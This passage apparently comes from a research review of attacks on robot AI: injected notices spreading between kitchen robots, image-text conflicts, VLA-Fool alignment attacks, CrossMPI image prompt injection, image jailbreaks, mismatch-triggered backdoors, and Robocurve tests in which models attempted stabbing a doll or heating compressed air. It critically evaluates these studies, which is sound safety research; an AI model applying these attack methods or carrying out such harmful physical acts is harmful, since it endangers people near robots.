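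Liu and colleagues don't explain how an attacker would get access to the records. They assume that some earlier part of the system has been deceived or compromised. In their demonstration, a humanoid robot left its route and walked towards a computer, but they typed the description of the scene by hand because the robot did not send images to its planner. CHAI and Shawshank used cameras or rendered images with older models, while ESTI used 2026 models without images, so these tests don't show how well a 2026 model would resist a printed sign.

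### Notices that spread between robots

Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, studied a system in which one language model, GPT-4o-mini, directs up to three robots in a simulated kitchen. They simulated a notice on a counter or wall by adding its text directly to a robot's list of observations. The system has no text recognition, so they call their success rates an upper bound on what a real notice would achieve. They ran each attack only five times per condition, so the individual figures are rough.

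They tried five ways of getting a single robot to break two objects when its task was to put food in a fridge. Their attack success rate is the average share of the attacker's steps that the robot completed, so an attack that got the robot to break only one of the objects scores 50%.

| Style of the text | Attacker's steps completed | Share of the real task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 20% | 80% |
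| Claim of higher authority | 50% | 0% |
| Notice about a supposed hazard | 70% | 47% |
| Commands in the robot's own action format | 70% | 60% |
| False report that the real task is impossible | 20% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini distinguishes somewhat between a notice and an order. A bare instruction succeeded 50% of the time in the owner's task description, compared with 20% among the observations. For the middle three styles in the table, the difference was 10 points or less, so a plausible reason or an official tone seems to be enough to erase most of the distinction. The false report had a different effect from the other styles. It stopped all work on the real task but seldom got the robot to carry out the alternative action it proposed.

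Longer attacks were much harder. When the goal was to put a knife in a microwave and close the door, which takes four steps in the right order, the average for three of the styles fell from 63% to 15%. The same text in the task description achieved between 35% and 60%. Nagaraja and colleagues explain that the system's planner never receives the observations. But they later report that the planner used a robot's altered observations to create harmful subtasks, so this explanation is doubtful. A notice seems better suited to triggering one quick act than to directing a long sequence.

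One quick act can still do lasting damage. In another task, the robot had to put a plate, a mug and a bowl in the fridge, and the command on the notice was to break the mug. The robot broke it in 19 of 20 runs, always before trying to put it away. In 10 of the 80 runs in the first set of single-robot tests, the robot completed both its own task and the attacker's, so a supervisor who checked only whether its own task was done would have missed the attack.

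In a test with two robots, text in the observations of the robot listed first led the second to carry out some of the attacker's steps in all five runs, and in three of five runs when the test was repeated. Text in the second robot's observations never affected the first. With three robots, the harmful task again passed from the first robot to the later ones, but never from the last to the earlier ones.

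Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the prompt, saying that the model has already chosen the first robot's action by the time it reaches the text in the second robot's observations. But one call to the model covers both robots, and a language model processes the whole prompt before it writes any output. A simpler explanation that fits the results at least as well is that the model keeps the first robot on the original task and gives any extra job to a later one. When both robots saw the text, the second performed an average of 7.2 harmful actions and the first 2.4. An investigator who looked only at the robot that broke the mug could easily miss that another robot had seen the notice.

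## Conflicts between the camera image and the instruction

Multimodal confusion is a failure in which the image and the text disagree and the model resolves the conflict wrongly. For example, if a robot's owner asks for salt and the shelf holds only sugar, the robot should stop or report the problem. Bringing the sugar would be multimodal confusion, even if nobody had put a patch or a sign in front of the robot's camera.

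Researchers have no agreed name for this failure. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys threats to models that combine several kinds of input. It uses "modality misalignment" when image and text features stop matching, and "modality conflicts" when contradictory or unbalanced evidence misleads the model as it combines them. *LangGap* (2026), a study of robots that ignore their instructions, lists "modality imbalance", "information collapse" and "modality collapse" from three earlier papers. Some of these terms describe the inputs, some the model's internal features and some its behaviour, so two papers that use the same word may have measured different things.

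### Different answers to the same content

Models are inconsistent across images and text even without an attacker or a conflict. To measure this, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave 15 models the same questions in three formats. One was typed text, another was a picture of that text, and the third was a mixture, such as a typed question about a passage shown as a picture. They call the test REST, short for Render-Equivalence Stress Tests. Its main score is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer in all three formats:

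consistency = (questions with the same answer as text, picture and mixture) / (all questions)

None of the models was fully consistent. The table shows seven of them. The last column gives the share of questions that the model got wrong in some format, out of those it solved in at least one.

| Model | Same answer in all three formats | Solved in one format, failed in another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 8.7% |
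| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 40.3% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6% | 98.0% |

The lowest scores partly reflect weak models. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's score is close to 6.25%, the rate at which three random guesses at a question with four options would agree. Phi-4 is a better example of inconsistency because, on one set of arithmetic problems, it solved 85.9% in at least one format but only 36.7% in all three.

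A model could also give different answers because it misread the picture. The researchers therefore used clear black text on a white background and left out long questions and those with LaTeX formulas. They also asked each model to transcribe every picture, and the figures above cover only questions whose letters and digits the model copied perfectly. Including the misread questions lowered the scores by at most 1.6 points, so misreading explains very little of the inconsistency. Telling the models to transcribe the picture before answering didn't reliably help. It raised Phi-4's accuracy on science questions by 9 points but lowered DeepSeek-VL2-Small's accuracy on general knowledge by 13 points.

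Most models did best with typed text. GPT-4o-mini, for example, answered 84.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly when they were typed and 77.0% when they were shown as pictures. But these questions came from public tests, so the models may have been trained on them as text. To rule this out, the researchers wrote new problems with simple simultaneous equations. They conclude that models are inherently better with text, but on the new problems six of the 15 models did at least slightly better with pictures. The advantage of text is therefore less certain than the inconsistency between formats, which is well established.

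REST+ is a harder version of REST that shows each of 1,085 questions in ten visual styles, which vary in font, resolution and colour. The best model, InternVL3-14B, scored 72.1%. Font made little difference, but most models did better with coloured text than black. This fits the sign attacks on drones and cars, where changing only the colour could alter the model's decision.

### Where the answers diverge inside the model

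The REST paper suggests that models are inconsistent because they store image features and text features in separate regions. Its test of this explanation used 1,000 photographs with one-word labels. The test compared the average embedding of each photograph with those of all the labels and measured how often the most similar label was the right one. Models that scored higher on this matching test also tended to be more consistent on REST.

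That is only a correlation, since a generally better model might do well on both tests. The researchers leave the question of cause to future work. They also found that pictures of written words matched typed words more closely than photographs of objects did, which may help explain why a printed label can override the appearance of the object it is on.

In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) looked for the part of a model's features that carries the answer. They studied three models that accept sound, images and text. They compared the models' answers to matching sound and image inputs, so their results may not apply to conflicts between images and text.

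Each question had four options. Cho and Park trained a simple classifier to predict the model's choice from its internal features at the point where it chooses a letter. The classifier needed only three directions, which Cho and Park call the answer subspace, among the thousands of dimensions such features typically have. A second classifier used the remaining features to predict whether the sound and image versions would lead to different answers, and two directions captured most of the information it could use.

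They then pushed the features along each set of directions to see whether the answer changed:

h′ = h + α · B · δ

Here h is the original set of features, B contains the directions under test, δ sets the direction of the push within them, and α sets its size. The largest pushes within the answer subspace changed 83% to 100% of answers. Equivalent pushes along the two directions that predicted disagreement had about as much effect as pushes in random directions.

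Cho and Park also tested questions on which the sound and image versions had led to the same answer. When they pushed the answer subspace for only one version, the answers differed in 77% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 25% when they pushed both versions in the same way. This shows that a shift in the answer subspace is enough to cause disagreement. The result is unsurprising, because changing one of two matching answers will normally make them differ, and it does not explain what causes the shift in ordinary use.

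Features can predict disagreement without controlling the answer. This might also be true of the similarity between image and text features in the REST study. If so, training a model to make those features more similar would not necessarily make its answers more consistent.

### When the model trusts text over the image

When the image and the text contradict each other, a VLM often follows the text. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLMs on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For most of the questions, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the right answer and another that supported a wrong one. The researchers added one of these descriptions to the prompt, with a warning that it might contain errors.

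Their main measure is the text preference ratio. It covers only cases in which the model gives one answer from the image alone and a different answer from the text alone:

text preference = p_text / (p_text + p_image)

Here p_text is the share of cases in which the model, given both inputs, gives the same answer as it does from the text alone, and p_image is the share in which it gives the same answer as it does from the image alone. The table shows results for everyday photographs, each paired with a wrong description.

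| Model | Accuracy without a description | Accuracy with a wrong description | Text preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

The paper calls this "blind faith in text", but the term does not describe every model. Claude Sonnet almost always followed the image. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the image more often than the text, yet its accuracy still fell by 35 points. It probably gave many answers that matched neither input, and the text preference ratio leaves those answers out. A conflict can therefore cause a model to answer wrongly even when it does not follow the false text.

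Telling the model which input to trust had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference was 16.8% when it was told to focus on the text and 14.2% when it was told to focus on the image. Using a larger language model helped somewhat. LLaVA-NeXT's text preference was 85.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version and 67.6% in the 34-billion version. Phi-3.5 relied more on the text when the text came before the image in the prompt. Models also tended to follow whichever input made them more certain on its own. An attacker might therefore make a false description more effective by making the scene harder to see, although the study didn't test this.

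Deng and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from training mostly on text. Suppose a model learns from N text-only examples and M examples that combine images and text. Under their assumptions, the upper limit on its expected error contains the following terms, where ε measures how poorly learning from one kind of example carries over to the other:

text-only questions: M / (N + M) · ε

questions with images: N / (N + M) · ε

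With nine text-only examples for every combined one, the terms are 0.1ε and 0.9ε. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, since the actual errors could be far below either limit. An experiment with 1,000 additional training examples, some with correct descriptions and some with wrong or irrelevant ones, gives better evidence that training matters. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with wrong descriptions rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, while its accuracy with correct descriptions fell from 92.3% to 87.6%.

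Deng and colleagues did not test robots or driving systems, but the bias could affect robots that give a VLM both a camera image and text about the scene. DriveLM, for example, includes earlier answers as text when it asks later questions about the same road. If an attack makes the model miss a pedestrian in its first answer, that wrong answer could outweigh a clear view of the pedestrian when the model answers later questions.

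### When the robot follows a familiar scene

VLAs can have the opposite problem and ignore the text. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed LIBERO's simulated tasks in seven ways and measured how often ten robot models still succeeded. Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest effect of the seven. Moving the camera usually lowered success much more.

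| Model | Success, unchanged | Reworded instruction | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 26.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 81.5% | 59.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 61.0% | 15.8% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 63.3% | 66.4% |

A robot might cope with new wording because it understands language well or because it hardly uses the instruction. To find out which, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and its success rate on the Object tasks stayed about the same. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot usually moved toward the original object.

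The conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong to apply to all ten models. OpenVLA lost nearly 50 points when the researchers reworded its instructions, so the wording clearly affected what it did. But a model can be sensitive to wording without understanding it, since an unfamiliar sentence may disrupt a movement it learned with a different sentence.

LIBERO's design makes it easy for a model to succeed without the instruction. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only by tiny changes in where objects start. If a certain arrangement of objects always came with one task in training, the model can identify the task from the picture alone.

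*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) provides a clear test of this explanation by replacing every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". The robot ran π0 with the paper's own method added. Its success rate was still 96.2% on the Object tasks, 79.0% on Spatial and 69.4% on Long, but only 5.4% on Goal. The ten Goal tasks use the same objects in the same layout, so the camera image doesn't show which task to do.

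Fei and colleagues report that removing the instruction made OpenVLA-OFT significantly worse only on the Long tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the Goal result, because the ten Goal tasks share a layout and no model can tell from it which task is wanted. The two studies used different models, but that alone does not seem to explain the difference.

LIBERO-PRO shows that a robot may ignore the current camera image as well as the instruction. The researchers told a robot to put salad dressing in a basket, then replaced the dressing with alphabet soup. The robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the robot reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it made nearly the same movement as before. These are individual demonstrations without success rates, but they suggest that the robot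 was repeating a learned movement triggered by the general scene.

Zhou and colleagues also moved the target object by measured amounts. OpenVLA and π0 always failed once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual position, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units. In the Goal runs with changed object positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, and OpenVLA and π0 never did. Newer training may therefore reduce the problem, although 38% is still low for a task that the robot can normally do.

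Repetitive training data probably contributes to VLAs' neglect of instructions. *LangGap* cites an audit of VLA datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. Training on the same few sentences thousands of times with the same scenes does little to teach a model what each word refers to. VLMs, by contrast, learn from large amounts of varied text, which may be why they rely on text too much while VLAs rely on it too little. The tests also differ, because the text in Deng and colleagues' experiments describes the picture, whereas the text in LIBERO gives an order.

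Results for newer models depend on which language test is used. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ranked six models on the reworded instructions from LIBERO-Plus and on a separate set of paraphrases, LIBERO-Para. The two rankings correlated only moderately (0.60). Cosmos Policy came second on the LIBERO-Plus instructions, with 89.1% success, but fifth on LIBERO-Para, with 70.5%. Both tests reword the instruction without changing the task, so a robot could ignore the words and still succeed wherever the scene alone shows which task to do. Asking for a different object in the same scene is a better test of whether a robot follows instructions.

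### How an attacker creates a conflict

The easiest way to exploit a robot that relies on familiar scenes is to move objects. Someone who knows that a kitchen robot always takes oil from the left of the stove could put a bottle of cleaning fluid there. The attacker would not need a printed pattern or knowledge of the model's weights. The soup demonstration in LIBERO-PRO shows that such a swap can work in a simulator, although nobody in that study tried it as an attack on a real robot.

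An attacker with the model's weights can instead try to break the match between words and image regions directly. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, describe a set of attacks on OpenVLA called VLA-Fool, one of which changes the image and the instruction together. It makes the following loss as large as possible:

L_mis = (1/NM) · Σ_i Σ_j | cos(p_i, w_j) − cos(p′_i, w′_j) |

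As in EDPA's formula for the match between image and text, p_i is the embedding of image region i, w_j is the embedding of word j, and primes mark values under attack. Unlike EDPA, this attack also changes the words. The loss is the average change in similarity over all N × M pairs of regions and words.

Suppose an image shows a cup in one region and a plate in another, and the instruction contains the words "cup" and "plate". The third column of this table shows an attack that makes the model match "cup" to the region with the plate and "plate" to the region with the cup.

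| Region and word | Before the attack | Matches swapped | Matches strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup region, "cup" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cup region, "plate" | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Plate region, "cup" | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Plate region, "plate" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

For the swapped matches, the four changes are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. Their average, 0.4, is the loss. The word "cup" now matches the plate region best, so a robot asked for the cup might reach for the plate.

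The last column gives the same loss because its changes, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, also add up to 1.6. But here each word matches the correct region even more strongly than before. As with EDPA, the loss does not distinguish a broken match from a better one.

### Why a large loss may not produce the action an attacker wants

Even when the matches break, the loss doesn't specify what the robot should do next. The language model still turns the altered embeddings into movements, and the robot might choose the plate, reach for empty space, stop, or complete the task because the scene looks familiar. The loss could be the same for all of these outcomes, although some are dangerous near a person and others are harmless.

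Yan and colleagues write that their loss also includes a term for how far the action changes, but the formula they print contains only the similarities, and their discussion of the results describes the attack as working purely on the mismatch. They count any wrong action as a success for the attacker, so their high failure rates don't show that the attacker can control the robot. They found that the robot sometimes completed its task despite a large loss, when the altered scene and instruction still roughly resembled the originals. This contradicts their claim that breaking the match is enough to make the robot fail.

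It is also unclear whether the broken match between the image and the words causes most of the failures. An attack on the image can change their similarity only by changing the image embeddings, and that change could disrupt even a robot that did not use the words. The researchers could separate the two effects by comparing their attack with one that changes the image embeddings by the same amount but preserves their similarity to the words.

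An attacker who wants a particular result needs a targeted attack. The survey by Li and colleagues describes attacks on VLMs that move an image's embedding towards that of a chosen text or picture, instead of just away from its original position. In the example above, a targeted attack would try to make the plate region match the word "cup". This would give the attacker some influence over which object the robot picks, but not over how it moves or what it does with the object afterwards.

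VLA-Fool also creates conflicts by rewriting only the instruction, which would require access to the robot's text input. One version replaces an object's name with a vague phrase such as "the one". Others change a colour or size, make a position less precise, or add a negation. In one demonstration, the robot normally put a bowl in the top drawer, but it failed when the attack removed the word "top".

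These failures are hard to interpret. If a cabinet has three drawers and the instruction doesn't specify one, a person might also open the wrong drawer. If the attack changes "red" to "blue" and the robot correctly picks up the blue object, the simulator records a failure because it checks for the original goal. A robot that ignored the instruction and repeated its usual movement would appear to resist the attack.

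An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data could use a conflict between the picture and the text as a hidden trigger. Li and colleagues describe work by Zhong and colleagues in which a mismatch, such as a wrong colour or object description, activates behaviour that the attacker planted during training. Ordinary tests could easily miss such a trigger if their pictures and instructions always agree.

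## Images that lead a model to accept harmful requests

An image jailbreak is an image that leads a VLM to answer a harmful request it would refuse if it received only the text. Small changes in colour that mean nothing to a person can have this effect, so the image doesn't need to contain text or show anything harmful.

### Why an image can weaken a refusal

An image is a continuous input, so an attacker who has the model's weights can change it in small steps by following the gradient. Text doesn't allow such small steps because each token must come from a fixed vocabulary.

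The VLM converts the altered image into vectors and passes them to the same language model that receives the request. These vectors don't have to match any word in the vocabulary. Developers can train a model to refuse thousands of wordings of a harmful request, but those examples probably cover very little of the range of vectors an image can produce. Li and colleagues note that VLMs inherit their language models' jailbreak weaknesses, which attackers can exploit through an image while the text stays harmless.

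Jain and colleagues express the attacker's objective as a probability. For an attack on the image alone, it becomes

maximise over δ: P( F(x + δ, p) contains harmful content ), with no change in δ larger than ε

Here x is the original image, δ the change to it, p the request and F the model. A yes-or-no property such as "contains harmful content" has no useful gradient, so attackers optimize a smoother measure, such as the probability of particular harmful sentences or the score from a separate classifier.

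An image only has to make the model more likely to answer a harmful request and less likely to refuse it. It doesn't have to supply any harmful knowledge, because the language model may already have it. Suppose a model begins its reply with a refusal 98% of the time and with an answer 1% of the time. An image that changes these figures to 30% and 65% may be enough, since the model writes the rest of its reply to fit the opening.

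Two studies from 2023 showed that images can lead a model to accept harmful requests. Qi and colleagues used full access to a model's weights to optimise a single jailbreak image that made harmful text more likely. Bailey and colleagues showed that altered images could also mislead a model or make it leak the contents of its context. Li and colleagues describe two other methods. Shayegani and colleagues altered images so that their embeddings were close to those of harmful content, which meant the typed request could stay harmless. FigStep puts a reworded version of the harmful request into the image as readable text, much like the harmful notices tested on household robots.

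Image jailbreaks have since become a common subject of research. Jain and colleagues tabulate 65 studies, of which 21 target a model's safety training and 58 use images or video.

In the basic jailbreak, the attacker supplies both the harmful request and the image, so the attacker is the robot's user or has taken the user's place. A jailbreak image on a warehouse wall would do little by itself, because the workers would still be asking the robot to move boxes. An attacker who cannot give the robot instructions needs an image that also changes its task.

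### Replacing the user's task with an image

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) describes one such attack, CrossMPI. It alters the image but not the user's words to try to make the model carry out a different task.

The attacker chooses another question p_t and another image x_t as the target. In the experiments, p_t was a question about what animal or object was in the picture, and x_t showed a sheep, a cat or a phone. A user who asked about the colour of a bus might therefore get the answer "sheep". No model would refuse these harmless questions, so the experiments test whether an image can redirect a model but not whether it can overcome safety training.

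CrossMPI's loss has three parts. One raises the probability of the target answer, and another discourages fine-grained noise, which is easier to see and tends to depend on the particular model. The third is the new idea:

L_fuse = Σ_l ‖ H_l(p, x′) − H_l(p_t, x_t) ‖²

H_l is the set of internal features at layer l of the language model, p is the user's real question, and x′ is the altered image. The loss is small when the real question with the altered image produces nearly the same features as the target question with the target image. Earlier attacks mostly changed the image features before they entered the language model and were combined with the question.

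To choose the layers, Yang and colleagues asked MiniGPT-4, a VLM, which animal was in each picture and trained classifiers to identify the animal from the features at each layer. At layers 13 to 15, the classifiers' accuracy changed little when the researchers reworded the question, but fell by about 25% when they asked about a plant instead. They concluded that these layers combine the image with the meaning of the question.

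The choice of layers has only a small effect. Against one version of MiniGPT-4, the attack succeeded 90.16% of the time with the middle layers, 89.20% with early layers and 87.25% with the last ones. Yang and colleagues say they sampled 500 images from each collection, but most of their main results match percentages calculated from 102 or 103 images. If the tests used that few, a difference of one percentage point is about one image.

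### Transfer between vision-language models

When the source model was also the target, CrossMPI succeeded on up to 99.24% of images. The next table shows its success rate when the source and target models differed. MSCOCO and ImageNet are collections of photographs, and TextVQA contains images with text in them.

| Target model | MSCOCO | ImageNet | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 96.08% | 93.20% | 81.37% |
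| BLIVA | 91.18% | 94.17% | 88.24% |
| InstructBLIP | 90.57% | 94.17% | 82.35% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna | 90.20% | 69.90% | 51.82% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | 28.43% | 27.18% | 52.94% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.75% | 29.41% | 20.59% |

The average success rate is 66.36%, but the rate varies sharply between target models. MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and BLIVA all build on parts of BLIP-2, so an image made on one of them encounters similar components in the others. Qwen2.5-VL is the newest of the six models and comes from a different family. Even images made on its predecessor, Qwen2-VL, seldom worked on it. On TextVQA, those images succeeded 20.59% of the time, while images made on the other three source models succeeded between 8.82% and 10.78% of the time.

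Transfer also depended on the direction. On MSCOCO, images built on the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 succeeded in 90.20% of attempts against the Vicuna version, but images built on the Vicuna version succeeded in 28.43% of attempts against the Llama 2 version. The two versions use different language models, so sharing other components is not always enough for attacks to transfer reliably.

The table uses the best source model for each target. An attacker who can't test images on the target wouldn't know which source that is, so 66.36% is an optimistic figure for a real attack.

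Yang and colleagues compared CrossMPI with four earlier attacks and reported an average lead of 49 points. Two of those attacks averaged less than 13%, which makes the lead look large. The strongest, CI, averaged 40.73% in their results table, although their discussion gives 54.57%. On ImageNet pictures, CI beat CrossMPI against Qwen2.5-VL by 56.36% to 29.41%.

CI makes the image's features resemble those of the target picture, and its altered images contain faint but visible shapes of sheep, cats or phones. This makes these success rates hard to interpret, because a model that replies "cat" may have answered a different question or may have seen a cat in the picture. The main comparison also has no results for unaltered images, though their rate is probably low, since the team left out pictures of the same kind of object as the target.

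A robot's camera would make the attack much harder. CrossMPI changes the whole digital image, by up to about 16 of 255 levels per colour value, and the attacker must know the exact image and the user's question in advance. Although the program rotates, scales and blurs the image during optimisation to make the attack more robust, randomly resizing and padding the finished MSCOCO images cut success against the Vicuna version of MiniGPT-4 from 90.20% to 4.90%. A printed copy would change more than that. The attack is more plausible against a robot whose user uploads a picture, or whose camera feed the attacker already controls.

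Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that image jailbreaks rarely transferred between VLMs. CrossMPI's high rates don't contradict this, because its images didn't have to overcome a refusal. The weak results on Qwen2.5-VL fit the earlier finding, and the strong ones show that an image made for one model can get a closely related model to give a chosen, harmless answer. Patches that disrupt movement have transferred between quite different robot models, but they only need to cause some kind of failure, whereas a jailbreak has to elicit a coherent answer to a harmful request.

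Access to the model is therefore still a serious obstacle for an attacker. In *AdvEDM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it impractical to assume that an attacker fully knows the VLM in a robot or vehicle. The six targets in the CrossMPI study were all openly available models, and most were several years old. That study's results are weak evidence on whether an image could jailbreak a private model that a company runs on its own servers.

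### From a harmful answer to a harmful act

A chatbot that explains how to hurt someone has already produced the harmful output. If the same model plans for a robot, the explanation does nothing until something turns it into movement. The model has to break the request into steps that the robot has skills for, using objects it can find and reach, and the controller then has to carry out each step. The chance of a harmful act is roughly

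P(act) = P(accept) × P(workable plan, if accepted) × P(carried out, if the plan is workable)

If a model accepts 90% of harmful requests, half of the resulting plans are workable, and the robot carries out 40% of those, then the harmful act happens in 18% of attempts. An image jailbreak raises only the acceptance rate, and accepted plans can still fail, as most hostile plans did in the simulator tests that put false facts in a planner's text. The other two rates rise as robots improve, so a jailbreak that is harmless on today's robots could be dangerous on better ones.

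The last two numbers depend on how the model controls the robot. Anthropic tested language models on balancing, walking and handling objects, and found that they mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly. They could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. The same harmful answer could therefore work on one robot but not another.

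Studies that score only a model's text don't test whether a robot would carry out a harmful request. Lindahl (2025) reports on tests at Carnegie Mellon in which several models called it acceptable or feasible for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife. This is a disturbing failure of judgement, but it doesn't show that a robot would have found the knife and picked it up. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, argues that tests should measure whether errors in perception lead to unsafe plans or physical actions.

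A request may also cause physical harm without containing any harmful text. An instruction to move a robot arm half a metre to the left is harmless in an empty room but may injure someone standing in its path. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes an attack called Blindfold, which uses innocent-looking language to hide an unsafe physical effect. Refusal training based on dangerous topics and violent words may miss such a request even without an image jailbreak.

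### Robots with no refusal to overcome

A vision-language-action model (VLA) such as OpenVLA outputs only movements and has no dedicated output for refusing an instruction. Developers could train a VLA to stay still when it receives a harmful instruction, but its training usually consists of demonstrations in which the robot follows the instruction. Safety training in the language model it was built from offers little protection once the model outputs only movements.

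Jones and colleagues (2025) adapted methods for jailbreaking language models into text attacks on VLAs. They aimed to control the robot's actions and had no refusals to overcome. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes the result as complete control authority over the robot. This is a much broader claim than any made for printed patches, which at best hold the robot at one chosen action. The text attack also requires changing the robot's instruction, which someone with only a poster can't do.

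An image jailbreak is therefore mainly a threat to robots in which a VLM reads the request and plans in words. Some robots have a VLM that plans and a VLA that carries out each step. If only the VLM can refuse, an attacker who can send instructions straight to the VLA doesn't need a jailbreak.

### Robocurve's tests on real arms

Robocurve, an American company that evaluates robots, has tested refusals on real hardware. Its profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, says that Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose language model, could control a pair of robot arms well enough for simple tasks and sometimes did better than MolmoAct2, an open-source vision-language-action model. Models that can refuse in words can therefore also carry out some physical tasks.

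In September 2026, Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test with five dangerous tasks, such as stabbing a baby doll and putting a metal tool into a toaster. The model sometimes had to recognise the danger from the scene because the instructions didn't reveal it. Each model tried every task 20 times, and human reviewers judged the results. The refusals and completions in this table come from Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*.

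| Model | Refused on safety grounds | Completed the task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 60 | 38 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 6 | 94 |

MolmoAct2 completed the fewest dangerous tasks of the three, but only because it usually failed at them. It cannot refuse in words, and counting only completed tasks would make it look the safest. Astra completed ten times as many, which fits the idea that the same lack of refusal is more dangerous in a model with better control.

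All 20 of Claude's refusals came from the doll task, according to Origo's *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026). That was the only task with a violent word in the instruction and a human-like object in the scene. Claude also completed 16 of 20 attempts to heat a can of compressed air. It may have recognised the familiar signs of violence without working out the physical danger in the other scenes, but each task used only one wording, which isn't enough to confirm this.

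In November 2026, a second Robocurve test, RoboSpoof, altered the camera images, which RoboHarm had not done. Arab48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) reports that RoboSpoof tested two models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google, all at their highest reasoning settings. Each model controlled two robot arms and received images from three low-resolution cameras.

The five tasks again included stabbing a doll, as well as pouring water into a toaster and mixing dangerous chemicals. The models saw each scene unaltered, blurred as if through an unclear lens, or edited with AI to hide the danger. The edits turned the doll into an apple and the toaster into a pot, and gave the chemicals the labels of ordinary drinks. Repeating every combination 12 times gave 300 trials for each kind of image. ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) gives the number of trials in which the model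 attempted the dangerous task.

| What the models saw | Attempts in 300 trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 81 | 27% |
| Blurred images | 263 | 88% |
| Edited images | 291 | 97% |

In a post that ASCII quotes, Robocurve says that altered video misled every model it tested and that the attempt rate reached 100% on some tasks, including the one with the doll. The attempt rate doesn't measure how often the arms completed the tasks.

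The 97% figure for edited images is less surprising than it sounds, because a model that sees an apple and is told to stab it has no reason to refuse. A person looking at the same screen would probably agree too. The edited images deceive the model about what is on the table, whereas an image jailbreak makes it comply with a plainly harmful request. An attacker would need control of the camera feed to edit the images this way, but someone in the room could get a similar effect by putting a false label on a bottle.

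The blurred images are more worrying because they contain no false object. With less information about what was in front of them, the models attempted the task about three times as often. A cautious system would stop or ask for a clearer view when it can't tell what it is about to cut or pour. Blurring also requires no access to the model's weights or gradients, and a smeared lens might have the same effect by accident. How likely that is depends on the strength of the blur, which the news reports don't include.

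The 27% for unaltered images is hard to reconcile with RoboHarm, where Claude and Astra together refused only 22 of 200 dangerous instructions. The models and some of the tasks were different. Arab48 also suggests that the models in the later test were instructed not to carry out harmful tasks, which could explain much of the difference. If so, those instructions helped a great deal when the images were clear but very little when they were blurred.

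## How success rates compare across the attack families

The attack studies use different robots, tasks and definitions of success, so their success rates can't be compared directly. A fairer comparison would run several families of attack on one model under the same conditions. VLA-Fool, the set of attacks that Yan and colleagues published in November 2025, comes closest to this. They used the camera image, the instruction or both to attack a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO.

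### VLA-Fool's tests on one robot model

The table gives failure rates for some of the attacks.

| Attack | Access | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the robot's arm | White-box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Patch posing as an object | White-box | 64.00% | 66.80% | 77.80% | 94.60% | 75.4% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Black-box | 76.19% | 96.67% | 83.33% | 83.30% | 84.87% |
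| Gaussian noise | Black-box | 21.43% | 86.67% | 19.05% | 66.67% | 48.46% |
| Random code added to the instruction | Black-box | 69.05% | 76.67% | 100% | 83.33% | 82.26% |
| Words replaced by following the gradient | White-box | 73.81% | 80.00% | 88.10% | 75.00% | 79.23% |
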